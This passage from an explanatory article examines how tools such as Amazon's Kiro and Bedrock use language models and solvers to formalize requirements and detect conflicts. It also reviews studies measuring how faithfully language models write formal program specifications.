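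In Amazon's example of rewriting, the property website starts with five requirements for deletion. The language model detects a conflict between removing the record and retaining it, and rewrites both requirements so that auditors can still access the record but users no longer see it. SiliconANGLE cites a clash between permanently deleting data and hiding it as an example of a mathematical impossibility that the solver identifies. In Amazon's example, however, the language model resolves this clash before any formula exists.

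Rewriting can also change what the client asked for. In the same example, the model adds three requirements, including one to refuse deletion if the property has active leases. That requirement is sensible, but the client never requested it. If it later clashes with another requirement, the solver will have found a conflict with the model's suggestion.

### Using disagreement to find ambiguity

A language model may translate the same sentence differently each time. Some differences are cosmetic, such as variable names, but others change the meaning. To tell them apart, a solver can look for a case where two translations give different results. If there is none, the translations are equivalent and belong in the same group.

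Kiro measures how scattered the translations are with semantic entropy. The usual formula for entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If ten translations all fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If they split into two groups of five, it is 1, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3. When the entropy is low, Kiro uses the most common translation. When it is high, Kiro discards the translations, and someone has to reword the requirement. In between, Kiro compares the two largest groups and describes a situation in which they differ. For "remove the record", the user chooses between a record that is gone entirely and one that is hidden but retained.

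This is a good way to find sentences with two plausible readings, but it only measures whether the translations agree with each other. If a language model misreads a sentence the same way ten times, the entropy is 0, so the user is never asked about it. The user can also let another language model choose the answers, but then the only person who knows what the request meant is not consulted.

According to Kiro's product documentation as of November 2026, when *Analyze Requirements* asks about an ambiguity, the user can select a suggested fix, type another answer, or dismiss the question if the ambiguity is intentional. The analysis takes minutes.

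Kiro handles background knowledge much as it handles translation. It samples possible facts from a language model several times and keeps those that appear often enough. Amazon considers language models quite good at translating individual requirements, but calls unwritten knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements and the area with the most room for improvement. It gives no figures to support this. Sampling is probably better at producing facts that are true of most businesses, such as that nobody can refund the same payment twice, than rules that only one company follows.

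### Five rules for an order system

Amazon illustrates the logical analysis with five rules:

- R1: When a customer submits an order and the stock is available, fulfill the order.
- R2: When a customer submits an order and the stock is not available, place the order on backorder.
- R3: Never place an order on backorder.
- R4: When a customer cancels an order, refund all its payments.
- R5: While an order is canceled and refunded, do not fulfill it.

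R2 and R3 conflict when a customer orders an out-of-stock item. The solver returns these two rules as a minimal core, and a careful reader would probably notice the conflict too.

A second conflict appears only after considering separately whether the item is in stock. Suppose a customer resubmits an order that is already canceled and refunded. If the item is in stock, R1 requires the system to fulfill the order and R5 forbids it. If it is not in stock, R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it. The system therefore has no acceptable response in either case.

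No two rules conflict in both cases, so a tool that only compared pairs of rules without splitting cases could miss the conflict. If the solver can set whether the stock is available, the minimal core consists of R1, R2, R3 and R5. R5 forbids fulfilling the order, so by R1 the stock must be unavailable. R2 then requires a backorder, which R3 forbids. Dropping any one of these rules makes the other three satisfiable. Without R3, for example, the stock could be unavailable and the order could go on backorder.

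### Can no program satisfy all five?

Amazon concludes that the rules "cannot be implemented". This is true only if the situations that trigger the conflicts can arise.

If a user asserts only the five rules, the solver returns "sat", because the rules all hold at a moment when nobody submits or cancels anything and the system does nothing. The specification is therefore not strictly contradictory. But it is unrealizable if the system has to handle every combination of inputs, because no response to an order for an out-of-stock item satisfies all five rules.

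Now suppose the shop accepts orders only for items in stock and never lets a customer resubmit a canceled order. Then a program can satisfy all five rules by fulfilling every submitted order, refunding every canceled one and never using backorders. R2 would have no effect because its condition would never be true.

Even so, the first conflict is probably real. R2 deals with orders for out-of-stock items, which suggests that the shop expects such orders. The second conflict is less certain, because no rule mentions resubmitting a canceled order. If the shop doesn't allow resubmission, the right repair is to add that fact to the background knowledge and leave R1 and R5 unchanged. If it does, the client has to decide which rule takes priority.

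In *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, Amazon's post introducing the feature, Sharma writes that Kiro uses mathematical logic "to validate that no implementation can satisfy both rules simultaneously". This claim needs the same qualification, because the proof applies only to the formulas, in situations that the formal model allows. It doesn't establish that the formulas match the rules or that those situations occur in the client's business.

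Kiro's analysis also reports gaps. None of R1, R2, R4 and R5 applies to an order that nobody is submitting or canceling and that isn't already canceled and refunded. Amazon treats this as a missing rule, although the client may want the system to do nothing here. A gap doesn't make a task impossible, since any response that obeys R3 is acceptable.

### "Impossible" in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses "impossible" differently in Bedrock, its service for building applications with language models. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare the claims in a text, such as a chatbot's answer, with a policy expressed in logic. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* defines "impossible" as a result in which contradictions in the premises or the policy rules prevent any valid conclusion. This result concerns the text and the policy, not whether anyone can write a program.

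The shop's pricing rules described at the beginning clash on a $60 overseas order. They imply both that shipping is free and that it isn't, so a checker could "prove" whatever a chatbot told a customer about such an order. It is more useful for the checker to report that no verdict on the answer is possible.

An "impossible" result can also occur when the policy is sound. If a customer describes an order as both domestic and overseas, and the policy treats these as exclusive, the description contradicts the policy. A developer who sees this result therefore has to find the source of the contradiction. Software meant to follow the policy has an impossible specification only if the policy contradicts itself.

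Another result, "translationAmbiguous", means that the text has more than one valid logical interpretation. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* explains that continuing the check would then be unsound, and that more context or a follow-up question may help. Bedrock has separate results for input that is too complex to process and input that it could not translate. A coding tool could divide its inconclusive verdicts in the same way, because a user's answer to a question can resolve an ambiguity but not a timeout.

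### How often do language models get the specification right?

Some papers use "sound" and "complete" in the opposite sense from others, so this section uses "too strict" and "too weak" instead. A specification is too strict if it rejects a correct program, which can lead to a false report that the task is impossible. It is too weak if it accepts a wrong program, which can hide a real conflict between requirements.

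Early results were poor even on small, clear tasks. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 189 programming problems, comparing their Lean specifications with ones that people had written or checked. One problem was to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. The correct precondition is k < length. The precondition k < length - 1 is too strict because it excludes the last element, and k < length + 1 is too weak because it allows a position just past the end. The best model, OpenAI's o3, avoided both kinds of error on 52.3% of the problems.

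That figure is out of date. SpecGuard later succeeded on almost all of the VERINA problems it attempted, although its agents, unlike o3, could correct compiler errors.

Real software issues are harder. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, given only the issue and the codebase. Three language models acting as auditors tried to find faults in each specification, by running candidate programs through a verifier and testing the assumptions against the existing code. A specification passed if a majority of them accepted it on every criterion. Averaged over three verification systems, 56% passed. The rates for each fault, averaged in the same way, bear on impossibility verdicts too:

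| Fault in the specification | Share of issues | Likely effect on a search for conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the required behavior | 42.5% | Hides conflicts |
| Rejects correct code | 13.1% | Creates false conflicts |
| Accepts faulty code | 3.9% | Hides conflicts |
| Excludes inputs the program must handle | 3.1% | Hides conflicts |
| Makes a false assumption about existing code | 1.9% | Either |

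The most common fault by far was omission. The model usually described functions correctly, but a fix often involves several functions and files, and it modeled too few of them. If these rates carried over to a tool that looks for conflicts, it would miss real conflicts more often than it reported false ones. The auditors were language models, so the percentages are estimates.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues without a formal specification and about 95% when Ma and colleagues supplied a correct one. It did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none. Of these self-written specifications, 92% of those for unresolved issues failed the audit, compared with 51% of those for resolved issues.

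Ma and colleagues could build reliable specifications because they had the correct fix and the hidden tests, which an assistant starting on a new task lacks. Although they had both, they state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

### When the program misleads the translator

A translator often has access to existing code, which helps with details but may contain the error that the specification should expose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 C programs from 500 programming-contest problems, including 903 programs that were wrong. Three language models received the problem description and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification for the verifier Frama-C.

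A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications for the 903 wrong programs mainly by running them on test cases:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification has invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Program fails, and the specification is faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Program fails, but the specification is wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
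| Program fails, and the specification is unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Program passes because the specification copies its error | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Program passes because the specification is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

About a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification classified as faithful. With GPT-5.5, 694 programs failed verification, all correctly, but only 235 of them had a specification known to be faithful. A correct verdict can therefore come from a bad translation, as it did in some of SpecGuard's certificates.

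The true share of faithful specifications is probably higher than the automatic method found. In a sample of 50 specifications from GPT-5.5, people judged 15 faithful, whereas the automatic method recognized only seven. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

Failed verification was even more misleading when the program was correct. Only 126 of GPT-5.5's specifications for the 500 correct programs passed verification. A tool that treated every failure as a mismatch between program and requirement would have rejected about three-quarters of the correct programs.

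In one of these failures, the specification may have been more faithful than the one that passed. The task was to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by adding every neighboring cell at each step. The program used the correct formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given the description, it defined the count step by step, and the verifier could not carry out the induction needed to prove that this definition matches the formula. GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification when it was given only the code, so the proof was immediate and would have been even if the formula were wrong.

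Letting the models revise their specifications helped, but not reliably. The success rate on wrong programs rose from 25% to 29% when the models first reasoned about the requirement in a separate step, then revised their specifications using feedback from the verifier and a language-model judge. GPT-5.5, however, did slightly worse with the revisions than with the separate first step alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated repair can bring a specification closer to what the faulty program does.

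They also compared the formal approach with HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about the program in ordinary language. On a subset with 200 correct programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 recognized 87.5% of them as correct, while the basic formal approach verified 25%. Informal judgment was much more accurate here, but it produces nothing that can be checked mechanically.

### A failed proof may not be the specification's fault

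*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to evaluate specifications separately from proofs. Six models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval exercises in the proof assistant Rocq. To test each specification, another run of a language model had to prove that the specification accepts the correct output for each of hundreds of inputs. The model also tried to prove that the specification accepts wrong outputs, which would show that it is too weak.

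The share of specifications that passed ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Only 30.5% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed passed the same test. Gemini was therefore close to the limit set by the prover, and its score doesn't mean that the other 72% of its specifications were wrong. Many specifications also failed because they did not compile, including 22% of Gemini's. The models date from late 2025 or earlier.

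Yang and colleagues conclude that a successful proof is good evidence about a specification, but a failed one is ambiguous. This is another reason for a coding tool to treat a missing proof as inconclusive.

### The case for intent formalization

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is now establishing what the code should do, rather than producing it. Intent formalization means translating a user's informal intention into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri distinguishes it from autoformalization, which aims to translate a complete text. A request for a program is usually incomplete, so the translator has to find out what the user left unspecified.

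Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could reasonably keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. If the translator chose the first reading but a test required the second result, a solver could prove a conflict that exists only because of that choice.

The specifications can be a few tests, conditions that a program checks while it runs, or full logical contracts for a verifier. They need not be complete or written in a special language. A team can start with tests for the points most likely to be misunderstood and specify more where errors would be serious. Lahiri concedes that most of the supporting research concerns small benchmark problems, and that side effects, concurrency and changes to existing systems remain difficult.

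In Lahiri's view, the central difficulty is that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct. Automated tools can still find many faults before the user gets involved. For example, they can check whether a specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects altered versions of them.

### Translations, examples and reviewers

Independent translations can reveal a misunderstanding if they disagree. Kiro compares several translations of one sentence. SpecGuard translates the description and the tests separately, although the two translations are hard to match afterwards. Translations that all come from the same language model are not fully independent.

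Judging an example takes less effort from the user than writing a formula. Lahiri helped develop TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, the question might be whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has established that the result should not contain duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that participants evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The effect is large, but the study was small and tested how well people judge code, not claims that a task is impossible.

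Human review of the formal text can catch errors that examples miss, but experts overlook some too. For the same shared-elements task, Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade duplicates, but it didn't require the result to contain every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the fault by altering correct outputs and testing which of the altered outputs the specification still accepted.

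*claimcheck* (2026) reports other results that support using both people and tools. One team read the specifications in its own benchmark for verified programs by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated. On a different benchmark, a language model judge missed a quarter of the specification failures that an executable test caught.

### What a certificate is worth to someone who can't read it

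A machine-checked proof of the verdict "impossible" may help a shop owner very little. The owner no longer has to trust the solver, but still has to trust that the formulas match the rules. Translation errors also appear to be much more common than solver errors. Z3 and cvc5 never gave contradictory answers in the comparison mentioned earlier, while 13% of the specifications that Ma and colleagues audited were too strict.

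This is a sound objection to giving the owner only a certificate. It is weaker if the tool also shows the situation that causes the conflict and quotes the original wording of the requirements involved. For the clash between R2 and R3, the owner can then judge whether customers can order items that are out of stock and whether the tool interpreted the rules correctly. The owner can answer both questions without knowing any logic, and a "no" to either means the conflict is false.

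In such a simple case, the owner hardly needs the certificate, because the conflict is obvious once someone points it out. The certificate matters more when the argument is too long to follow, such as one with dozens of rules and cases. The owner then depends on a summary in ordinary language, which may not match the proof if a language model wrote it. A colleague who can read the formulas could check the summary, and the certificate would at least save them from checking the solver's reasoning too.

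Omitted requirements are harder to expose because they produce no conflict. Kiro partly addresses this by generating examples of behavior that the requirements allow. For the web application, an example in which an export keeps running after its session ends would alert the client to the missing rule about live sessions. There are usually too many examples to show, so Kiro uses a language model to select the ones that seem surprising. The client learns of the omission only if the model selects an example that reveals it.
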